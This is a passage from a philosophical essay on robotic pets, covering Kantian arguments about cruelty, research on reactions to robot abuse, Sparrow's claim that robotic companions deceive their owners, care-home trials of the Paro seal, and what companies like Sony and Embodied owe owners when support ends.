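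The fourth condition does not fit the indirect pattern very well. Coeckelbergh calls it indirect because it rests on a human's doubt. But the reason to be careful when in doubt concerns the robot, which might have a claim on us. It also matters whether the doubt is sensible, since an owner's worry that her kettle suffers when it boils does not give the kettle any standing.

The first condition is closest to Kant's view, and it faces an objection from the American philosopher Robert Nozick in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If killing an animal is not wrong in itself, someone who keeps the difference between animals and people in mind should be able to do it without becoming cruel to people. Kant partly answers this for dogs by saying that cruelty dulls our shared feeling of their suffering, so someone who gets used to ignoring a dog's pain may come to ignore a person's. This answer is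 much weaker for an Aibo that has no pain to ignore; an actor who stabs a colleague with a stage dagger every night, for example, does not obviously become more violent.

A defender of Kant can reply that our habits of feeling may not depend on what we know. If the robot yelps when kicked and its owner has to suppress her pity to keep kicking it, she may be getting practice at suppressing pity. Psychologists would have to test whether that practice carries over to living dogs.

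### What watching robot abuse does and does not show

Abusing a robot might make someone crueller to animals, or it might only reveal that he is cruel already. Kant's argument depends on the first possibility. Most of the available evidence, however, is about how people feel when they hurt robots or see others hurt them. In a 2015 experiment by Kate Darling and two colleagues, people with more empathy hesitated longer before hitting a small toy robot with a mallet, at least when the experimenters had given it a name and a story. This suggests that how people treat robots may reveal something about them, but it does not show that hitting the toy made anyone less kind afterwards.

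Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, studied how people respond to watching robot abuse. They recruited 201 adults online, with an average age of about 44, and randomly showed each one of three videos lasting about 35 seconds. In one, a person broke the legs off a six-legged robot "spider" one at a time. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot, making it fall repeatedly. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot made by Unitree. Software analysed the viewers' faces through their webcams, and the viewers then rated their feelings and wrote about robot abuse and robot rights.

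| Average response | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger that viewers reported | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt that viewers reported | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief expressions of anger on viewers' faces | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported clearly more anger about the two-legged robot and the humanoid than about the spider. For guilt, only the difference between the spider and the two-legged robot was significant at the usual 5% level, although the paper's abstract also claims a significant difference for the humanoid. The result for facial expressions is fragile. If the three groups were equal in size, an average of 0.42 per person means about 28 brief expressions among 67 people, and a few expressive viewers could account for many of them.

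The researchers conclude that people protect robots more when the robots are more like humans. That may be right, but the videos also differed in the kind of abuse they showed. The spider suffered the most permanent damage and aroused the least anger, which seems to support their explanation. But some viewers thought the person breaking its legs was testing whether it could adapt, and they may have been less angry because they saw an experiment where others saw bullying. None of the robots was a pet, and the paper calls the Unitree robot a humanoid in one place and four-legged in another, so it is hard to tell how far the results apply to Aibo.

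In their written answers, viewers came up with most of the philosophical positions on their own. One thought that anyone who wants to treat a robot badly would probably want to treat people badly too, and another called the idea that robots should have rights no better than protecting a toaster. Some who saw the humanoid compared the abuse to torturing an animal. But Yang and colleagues did not measure how anyone treated animals, so their study did not test the viewers' belief that cruelty spreads. To test it, researchers would have to assign some people to mistreat robots over a period and then compare their behaviour towards animals with that of a control group.

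One person who had watched the spider video wrote that robots already have protection, and "It's called 'property law'." This is a good answer to someone who wants a new law against vandalising other people's robots. It does not answer Kant's concern about character, because property law generally lets an owner smash her own Aibo, which could harm her character just as much as smashing her neighbour's. Property law would also be the wrong kind of protection for a moral patient. Laws against cruelty to animals protect a dog from its owner as well as from strangers, because the dog can suffer. Property law may be sufficient, or nearly so, if Aibo cannot be wronged, but a later robot that can be wronged would also need protection from its owner, the person who spends the most time with it.

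### Building a pet that lives to please

Suppose a company could build a robotic pet that was a moral patient, and designed it so that the only thing good for it was pleasing its owner. The pet would be happy when its owner laughed and miserable when she was displeased. This is coherent, because a being's good can depend on someone else's wishes and still be its own, as when a father is happy only if his children are. The company might even claim to have solved the problem of robot welfare, since what was good for the pet would also be what the customer had paid for.

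In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen similarly argued that it could be permissible to build robots that want to do work people find unpleasant, even if those robots were sophisticated enough to be persons. Unlike a slave, a robot that loves doing laundry does not do it against its will. Engineers chose its desires, but nobody chooses their own first desires, and people do not disown theirs just because evolution and upbringing produced them. Refusing to build the robot would not benefit it either, since it would then never exist.

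Schwitzgebel and Garza took the opposite side in 2020, at least for artificial beings with the moral status of humans. They argued that designers should give such beings self-respect and the freedom to explore other values, as Witkowski and Schwitzgebel explain. A being that matters as much as its owner should not think it exists for her convenience. The problem is clearest when the owner wants something trivial. If a pet would gladly let its body dry out permanently rather than interrupt a dance that mildly amuses her, it undervalues itself, even though it does not complain.

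A robotic pet need not be anything like a person, so it may be too much to expect self-respect of it. Dogs are a closer comparison. People have bred them to be docile, attentive and eager to please, and few owners think a spaniel's devotion makes it a victim. But pleasing people is only part of what is good for a dog. A spaniel also enjoys running, eating, sleeping in the sun and sniffing where other dogs have been, and it can enjoy most of these with an owner who never praises it. Breeding dogs to be easy to train can also leave them worse off. Some Labradors carry a genetic variant that makes them hungrier than other dogs, and the variant is unusually common among assistance dogs, perhaps because a hungry dog is easier to train with food.

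The robot that lives only to please lacks a dog's other sources of well-being. If its owner becomes depressed, loses interest or dies, nothing else can go well for it. Its designers could have given it a taste for sunlight or for exploring the house, but did not. It therefore has grounds to complain about how it was made, even if its life is worth living overall. Petersen might answer that a different design would have produced a different pet, so this one has no complaint. But we would think badly of a breeder who deliberately produced dogs that panicked whenever they were alone, even though those particular puppies would never have existed otherwise.

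If the company learned after the sale that many owners were neglecting their pets, it could also send out an update that made the pets enjoy neglect. On the view that a being is well off when it gets what it wants, this would be as good for the pets as persuading the owners to come home earlier. Most people would object to giving a lonely dog even a harmless drug that made it content in an empty flat, because they would think the dog had lost something by no longer wanting company. It is less clear that the robot would lose anything, because there may be no fact about what it ought to want apart from what the company last decided. This is a reason to doubt that the robot's good would be as fully its own as a dog's is.

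The maker or owner of such a pet would probably owe it more than a stranger would. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel compare the duties of people who create artificial beings with those of parents to children and owners to pets. In each case, someone voluntarily makes another being vulnerable and dependent without that being having any say. In an earlier paper, Schwitzgebel and Garza rejected an argument that a manufacturer might make, that the pet should be grateful to exist on any terms. They imagined a couple who have a child on the understanding that they may painlessly kill him later if he becomes too expensive. The parents wrong him when they kill him, even though he may have had several good years that he would otherwise have missed.

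All this assumes that the company knows the pet is a moral patient. For doubtful cases, Schwitzgebel and Garza propose the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle, which is to avoid creating artificial beings if it is unclear whether they deserve moral consideration similar to that of humans. Owners of such a being would have to either make real sacrifices for something that may feel nothing or mistreat something that may matter as much as they do. A robot dog whose moral status was unclear would present a smaller version of the same problem.

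The scale of the problem depends on how many people buy such pets. Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts a robotic pet as a "digital mind" if it has enough of certain observable traits, such as stable goals, a personality of its own and the ability to learn. He assumes for his projection that a viable product will appear within about ten years and that a growing share of people who would otherwise have got an animal will choose a robot, starting with technology enthusiasts. The possible outcomes range from robotic pets remaining toys, because nobody ever markets a viable product, to robots making up a significant portion of new pets.

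Shiller's median estimate for digital minds of all kinds, including chatbot friends and game characters, is about 253 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050, with very wide uncertainty. He expects robots to be a fairly small part of these totals. Robotic pets become more prominent when he also considers how long each system is active and how strongly it shows the traits. He assumes that a robotic pet is active for three hours a day, or 1,095 hours a year, and a virtual friend for six hours a week, or 312 hours a year. Both have the same trait score, so one pet counts for about three and a half virtual friends.

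These are guesses about products that do not yet exist, and Shiller deliberately measures only whether a system looks like a moral patient. A lasting personality and apparent goals of its own would also make a robotic pet worth buying. Companies that compete to sell such pets will therefore have a commercial reason to build systems of doubtful moral status, which Schwitzgebel and Garza want them to avoid.

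## Whether robotic pets deceive their owners, and what makers owe them

A robotic pet that feels nothing can mislead its owner into thinking it cares about her. This worry is nearly as old as Aibo. By 2002 Sony had sold about 90,000 Aibos, and some researchers were proposing robotic pets as company for lonely old people. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow called that goal "misguided and unethical" in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), and much of the later debate responds to his paper.

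### Sparrow's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The main benefits of a robotic pet depend on its owner's mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal.
2. Keeping up this mistake is a bad kind of sentimentality, and it breaches a weak duty that people have to themselves to see the world as it is.
3. It is wrong to design or sell something in order to bring about such a mistake, and it may be wrong if one merely foresees the mistake.
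4. So it is wrong to design or sell robotic pets as companions.

Sparrow starts from a high opinion of real pets. He accepts that stroking an animal can lower a person's blood pressure, but he cares more about companionship, which requires someone to share an experience with. A dog has its own experience of a walk. It also makes demands that its owner can't escape, which let her be kind or cruel. He even thinks that dogs can be loyal, brave or dishonest. To people who call this sentimental, he replies that a dog's devotion is one of the standard examples of devotion, so it makes as much sense to measure people against dogs as the reverse.

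In Sparrow's view, a robot without experiences can offer none of this. Its owner can't be generous to it, any more than to a tree. If she ran into a burning house to save it, she might look brave, but we could just as well call her foolhardy, as we would if she had gone back for her stereo. He also notes that makers promise less trouble than a real animal, even though trouble is much of what attaches people to animals. Families tell fond stories about the dog that ate the cake decorations. Programming a robot to be naughty can restore some of that trouble, but it makes the robot less convenient.

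He does not object to robotic pets as toys. Giving an ageing relative an Aibo for amusement is no worse than giving her a television. If she starts to treat it as a real pet, the giver has done her a disservice, and a giver who hoped for or foresaw this has wronged her.

### Does the owner have to be mistaken?

Most owners know they have bought a machine, so Sparrow needs to explain what they are mistaken about. He argues that affection for a pet is reciprocal, and that people could love a robot only if they believed it loved them back. In his view, an owner who sincerely says she loves her Aibo as she would a dog must unconsciously hold the false belief that it loves her back.

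This is the weakest step in the argument, because nothing an owner said could count as evidence that she was not deceived. Love also doesn't always require a belief that it is returned, since people love the dead and football clubs. Sparrow allows that someone may love a robot as she might love a car, so the dispute is about how closely love for an Aibo can resemble love for a dog before it requires a false belief.

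A reader may cry over the death of Anna Karenina while knowing that she never existed. Philosophers call this the paradox of fiction, because grief seems to require believing that someone has died. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, draws on proposed solutions to the paradox to argue that feelings for robotic pets need not be sentimental. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, similarly describe interactions with artificial agents as make-believe that extends to what the agent is doing when nobody is looking. An owner may ask her Aibo what it has been up to while knowing that it has spent the day on its charger. Paula Sweeney, in *Social Robots*, calls the imagined character a "fictional overlay" with wants and needs. She thinks that attachment to it can enrich a person's life without giving the robot any moral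 claim.

The American psychologist Sherry Turkle once took a similar view of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turned people's statements back into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was disturbed that students who understood the program still wanted to be alone with it. Turkle thought the students were only talking to it "as if" it were a person. In *Diary*, Turkle (2006) wonders whether she underestimated the connection. Newer machines prompt people to look after them, and people then want the machines to care in return.

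Her main example is a woman in a nursing home near Boston whose son had broken off contact with her. While holding Paro, the robotic seal, the woman came to believe that it was depressed too. She stroked it and told it that she knew life was hard. Turkle admits that she doesn't know how much of this a living pet would have understood, but she is sure that Paro understood nothing. She objects that the woman felt understood because the robot made eye contact and responded to touch, which people instinctively take as signs of a relationship.

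If the woman believed what she said, the fiction reply does not apply to her. But children say similar things to dolls, so her words alone do not prove that she believed them. A better test is how an owner would react if an engineer explained that the robot's sadness was a stored number. An owner who would cheerfully agree was probably playing a kind of game, while one who would be crushed was relying on the belief that the robot felt sad. The woman in Tokyo who worries about her Aibo's future but turns it off whenever it suits her seems to belong to the first group. Someone with dementia may be unable to keep track of the pretence. Premise 1 is therefore false of many owners, but most likely to be true of the frail people whose needs defenders of these robots cite.

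### What the trials found

Trials in care homes provide indirect evidence about premise 1. If the benefits came from the robot's lifelike responses, a working robot should help more than the same robot with its responses turned off. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) made this comparison in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They assigned each home at random to one of three groups. Residents in the first group had a working Paro for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. The second group had a Paro with its robotic features disabled, which made it a plush toy, and the third had their usual care.

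Residents talked to and looked at the working robot more than the plush version. On video, those with the working robot also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who received only usual care. But the working Paro did better than the plush one only on engagement, and scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the groups. So something soft to hold may account for much of the improvement in mood. This counts against a simple version of premise 1, although a confused resident might also take a motionless seal for a living animal.

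*From Dogs to Robots* (Dai, Ting and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 randomised trials with 1,073 participants to compare the effects of live dogs and of Paro on depression in people aged 60 or over. The trials used different questionnaires, so the paper reports effects in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less depression.

| Compared with a passive control group | Effect on depression | 95% confidence interval |
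|---|---|---|
| Live dogs | −2.04 | −3.03 to −1.04 |
| Paro | −1.21 | −2.79 to 0.38 |
| Other activities without animals | −0.65 | −1.94 to 0.64 |

The estimate for Paro favours the robot, but its interval includes zero, so the trials do not establish that Paro reduces depression. They do not establish that dogs work better than Paro either, because the two intervals overlap so much. The effect sizes are also hard to believe. An effect of −2.04 would mean that the average person who spent time with a dog ended up less depressed than about 98% of the control group. Antidepressants typically beat a placebo by about 0.3 on the same scale. The estimate for dogs combined with walking exercises was −4.82. Dai and colleagues rated only five of the 20 trials as having a low risk of bias, which may partly explain the large effects.

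Results for other outcomes are mixed. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a review of earlier reviews, includes a pooled analysis of 1,256 people that covered Paro, humanoid robots and lifelike dolls. Agitation fell by 0.38 standard deviations and positive mood rose by 0.43, but depression and quality of life did not change detectably. For loneliness, *Digital bridges to social connection* reports an effect of −1.17 (interval −2.24 to −0.11) for robotic pets compared with no treatment, based on two studies, one of a robotic cat and one of a robotic seal. *Wired for companionship* reports a smaller effect of −0.59 for social robots of all kinds, from 19 studies, only eight of which had a control group. In the other eleven, the improvement might have come from the researchers' visits.

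Sparrow predicted that a robotic pet would not increase the well-being of an isolated older person. If well-being depends on how people feel, these results are modest evidence against him, at least for mood and agitation. But he denies that feelings are enough. He imagines connecting our grandparents to a virtual reality machine that convinces them they are going to dances and skiing, while they lie in a drab room with hardly any visitors. Few people would call this an acceptable answer to the grandparents' loneliness, and Sparrow concludes that illusory experiences count for nothing in a human life.

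That conclusion is too strong. The machine replaces a whole life, whereas the residents in Australia had Paro for 45 minutes a week. If a resident stops crying because she thinks the seal is alive, her relief is worth something even though her belief is false. Sparrow's example is more convincing as an argument against the claim that Paro gives her a companion.

It also supports his practical worry that a care home might buy robots when it should arrange more human contact. He thinks old people are lonely largely because of how society treats them, and that a robot lets the community leave the problem to whoever pays for the robot. A ten-week trial can't test this. Researchers would have to follow care homes for years and record whether staff and relatives spent less time with residents who had a robot.

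### How bad is the mistake?

Sparrow calls the duty to see the world accurately a weak one. He accepts that people who overrate their abilities often perform better for it, and that self-deception can sometimes be virtuous. He thinks the duty applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship. Even then, he thinks calling the owner unethical rather than foolish may be overdramatic.

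The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford replied in 2012 that sentimentality about robotic pets is much like other small everyday indulgences, and is compatible with a commitment to truth. Parents who think their baby is unusually bright are not failing in any serious duty. This seems right about an owner who enjoys an hour with her Aibo in the evening. It is less convincing if she stops visiting her sister because she thinks the robot would be lonely, since she is giving up something valuable to prevent loneliness that the robot does not feel.

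Rodogno also argues that even if owners were sentimental, the usual reasons for considering sentimentality a vice would not apply to them. He worries instead that widespread use of artificial companions could deprive people of valuable ways of living through which they define themselves. One example might be the life of a dog owner who gets up at six in the rain to take the dog out.

Turkle also doubts that relationships with machines can teach people about empathy or ambivalence, and she asks what "loving" will come to mean. One woman praised Aibo as better than a real dog because it would never betray her or die suddenly. At an exhibition about Darwin, several children told Turkle that a robot would have done just as well as a live Galápagos turtle that sat still all day. Turkle's worry is also a problem for the fiction reply, because an owner with no false beliefs might still lose patience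 with companions that have needs of their own. But her evidence is anecdotal, and Donath makes a plausible case for the opposite effect in *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* She argues that compassion is more like a skill that grows with practice than a supply that runs out, so a child who looks after a Tamagotchi may be learning to care for others.

Sparrow doubts that such practice deserves any credit. His later paper *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots* argues that cruelty to a robot can reveal a real vice, but that kindness to one is no reason to praise the person, partly because it involves self-deception. Coeckelbergh's *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* (2021) questions this asymmetry and asks how much illusion it takes to prevent virtue. If the fiction reply is correct, many owners are under very little illusion, and Sparrow's point about self-deception does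 not apply to them.

The Irish philosopher John Danaher denies that robotic pets usually deceive their owners. In *Robot Betrayal*, he distinguishes a robot that signals a feeling it lacks from one that hides an ability it has, and he considers only the second a serious ethical problem. Nobody can look into another person's mind, so we judge one another's feelings by behaviour. When a scan reveals that someone who behaves normally has far less brain tissue than usual, we do not doubt their feelings. Danaher concludes that if a robot consistently acts in all the ways a loving companion would, its owner is justified in treating its love as genuine. His claim is about what counts as evidence of love, and he does not say that love consists of behaviour.

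Aibo would not pass this test, because its affection is neither complete nor consistent enough. It wags its tail and comes to be petted, but the one in Tokyo greeted a son as if he were his dead mother. A robot that performed much better would still raise the gaming problem if engineers had built it to convince people.

### Would a pet with norms of its own love its owner?

Sparrow says his arguments would no longer apply if someone gave a robot "real personality", by which he seems to mean experiences and emotions. Giving a robot a norm of its own would be a smaller achievement, and it would make only some of an owner's beliefs about the robot true.

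Suppose a woman brings water every morning to the self-repairing robot imagined earlier. She believes that it needs her, is glad to see her, and loves her. It does need her, because without water it would dry out permanently. But it could be glad only if it were sentient, and having a norm of its own does not guarantee sentience. Love requires more than gladness, since a dog may be glad to see anyone who brings food. So her concern for the robot would be a response to a real need, but she would be wrong to feel loved.

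This would still weaken premise 1. Sparrow lists the feeling of being needed among the benefits of a real pet, and the owner of this robot would have that benefit without being mistaken. Sparrow would probably not call her kind, because he connects kindness with an animal's capacity to suffer as well as with its needs. She could still take good care of the robot, as people do of old trees.

A sentient robotic pet designed to live for its owner's approval would really love her, but it would have loved anyone who bought it. Breeders have made dogs friendly too, but a dog can learn to avoid an owner who beats it, so its trust is some evidence of how she has treated it. The robot's love would not be evidence of this if she could never lose it.

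Selling a pet is not wrong merely because its owner falsely believes that it loves them. Some people imagine that their goldfish are fond of them, and few would blame the pet shop. But Sony's engineers designed Aibo to wag its tail, whereas nobody designed goldfish to swim up to the glass in a way that looks like affection. Sparrow's third premise concerns this difference.

### The maker's part in the illusion

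Sparrow leaves open whether the designers of robotic pets mean to deceive anyone, though he thinks some of the advertising suggests they do. Aibo's pauses make it look as if it were thinking, but *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* explains that the engineers also kept it visibly mechanical, partly so that people would not expect too much of it. They refused to let it speak for the same reason.

Whether a maker is to blame for a user's mistake depends less on whether it could foresee the mistake than on who is likely to make it and how much it will harm them. A publisher does nothing wrong by selling Sherlock Holmes stories, though it can foresee that a few readers will write him letters. A company that markets a robot to people with dementia knows that many of them will not be able to treat it as fiction, so it needs better evidence of benefit than a company that sells to hobbyists. Sharkey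 and Sharkey (2021) suggest legislation and an assessment framework to prevent harm from deception in such sensitive uses. An earlier set of published principles for robotics treats robot companions as toys that offer an "illusion of emotions". Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, finds this dismissive, because a robot might be both a tool and a companion with whom someone has an emotional bond. If so, buyers most need to know how the company may use that bond, and a warning label reading "this is only a machine", though true, would leave that out.

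### Whom the dog fetches for

Donath begins with an advertisement in which a boy sits by a lake with a shiny robot dog. If the dog were real, we could only guess at its thoughts, but we could be sure it was not planning to tell the boy to buy a new bicycle. With the robot, we would need to know who programmed it and who it reports to.

Donath calls the early Aibo "innocent" in this respect. It gave a false impression of sentience, but its designers wanted owners only to like it and play with it. She contrasts it with the voice assistant Alexa, which runs on Amazon's servers and helps people buy things from Amazon. She remarks that an Aibo had an owner, while Alexa has customers. She expects advertising to spread to robots for the same reason it spread to newspapers. In 1836 the French paper *La Presse* found that paid advertisements let it cut its price and gain readers. A robot dog is expensive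 to make, and a sponsor could make one affordable for an ordinary family.

A companion could also be more persuasive than a newspaper. Donath describes a 1996 study in which people answered questions about themselves more honestly when a computer showed plain text than when it had a human face and voice, because they wanted to make a good impression on the face. Someone who wants to please her robot may be open to its suggestions, which it can make gradually over years of living with her.

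Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with a handsome soldier whose letters another man has written. His clearest case of a hidden ability is a robot that looks away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. People take looking away to mean that they are no longer being watched, and the robot exploits this. Danaher thinks it is right to call this betrayal.

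The ERS-1000 raises more concern than its predecessors, even if nobody at Sony has a bad motive. Its cameras map the home and recognise faces, and its memories are kept on Sony's servers. Sony chose not to sell it in Illinois, where the law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting data about their faces. In 2019 Sony added a patrol function in Japan, which makes the robot walk round the home at set times, look for people it recognises and report to an app. A daughter could use this to check on her elderly father, which is a useful service if he has agreed to it. But if he thinks the dog comes to see him because it likes his company, he doesn't realise that it is checking on him in his own home for his daughter.

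Sales prompts could exploit affection more directly. A robotic pet might droop its tail whenever its owner's subscription is about to run out. The signal would be accurate in a way, because the robot would soon lose some of its abilities. But people respond to a drooping tail because it usually means an animal is unwell or unhappy, and here it would mean the company wanted a payment. A message on the owner's phone would give her the same information without making her feel she was letting her pet down.

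Remote updates also let Sony change the temperament of every connected Aibo overnight, a power no breeder has over a puppy already sold. An owner who has spent years training her Aibo would have good reason to object if an update undid the results. Sony therefore owes it to her at least to explain what an update will change and to let her refuse any part that safety does not require.

### When support ends

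Moxie was a small talking robot that sold for about 800 dollars. Its Californian maker, Embodied, designed it to help children practise conversation and cope with their feelings. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing after an expected round of investment fell through. The company warned that the robots would soon stop working, because they depended on remote servers for conversation. Most buyers could not expect a refund. Embodied also sent parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children. It then released OpenMoxie, free software that let owners with some technical skill run the robot from a home computer.

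Early Aibos fared better when Sony withdrew its support, because they did not need its servers and independent repairers only had to find parts. Repairers can also replace an ERS-1000's leg motor, but not Sony's servers. If Sony shut those down without a substitute, working robots would lose much of what their owners value in them. Sony still runs the service in late 2026, but sales have ended, so new buyers will no longer help pay for it.

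At that point the makers have obligations to the owners, not to the robots, since there is no good reason to think that a Moxie or an Aibo is a moral patient. They owe their customers more than the maker of a connected light bulb does, because a company that presents its robot as a friend invites people, some of them children, to become attached to it, and can foresee how they will feel when it stops responding. It matters little here whether Sparrow is right that this attachment rests on an illusion. If he is, the company profited from the illusion and should not leave its customers to deal with the consequences alone. If he is wrong, the company is about to destroy something of real value to them.

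Owners should therefore have several months' notice, a copy of the robot's stored memories and a version of the software that works without the company. A company that has run out of money may be unable to provide any of these, so it needs to prepare them while it is still selling robots. It could, for instance, deposit the software with a third party that would release it if the company closed. Embodied produced OpenMoxie only after announcing its closure, and a company that failed more suddenly might have left owners with nothing.

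Recent laws cover parts of the problem:

- California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are dealing with an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. It applies to systems that hold humanlike conversations, so it might cover a successor to Moxie but probably not a robot that barks. Nobody mistakes an Aibo for a person in any case, and the law does not deal with the belief that a machine loves its owner.
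- The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people access to the data that their connected products generate. An owner could use it to save a robot's records before a service closed, though the records would be of little use without software that could read them.
- The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products, from December 2027, to provide security updates for a stated period, normally at least five years. It does not require them to keep a pet's personality running.
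- EU rules that took effect in July 2026 oblige manufacturers to repair certain goods after the guarantee has expired. The list includes washing machines and phones but not robotic pets.

Buyers often cannot find out how long support will last. In November 2024, shortly before Moxie's maker, Embodied, closed, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission checked the web pages for 184 connected products. For nearly 89% of the products, they found no statement of how long the company would provide software updates. A stated end date would help people decide whether to give a child or a widowed parent a companion that may last only as long as a company's servers. It would not have saved Moxie, because Embodied's closure was unplanned.
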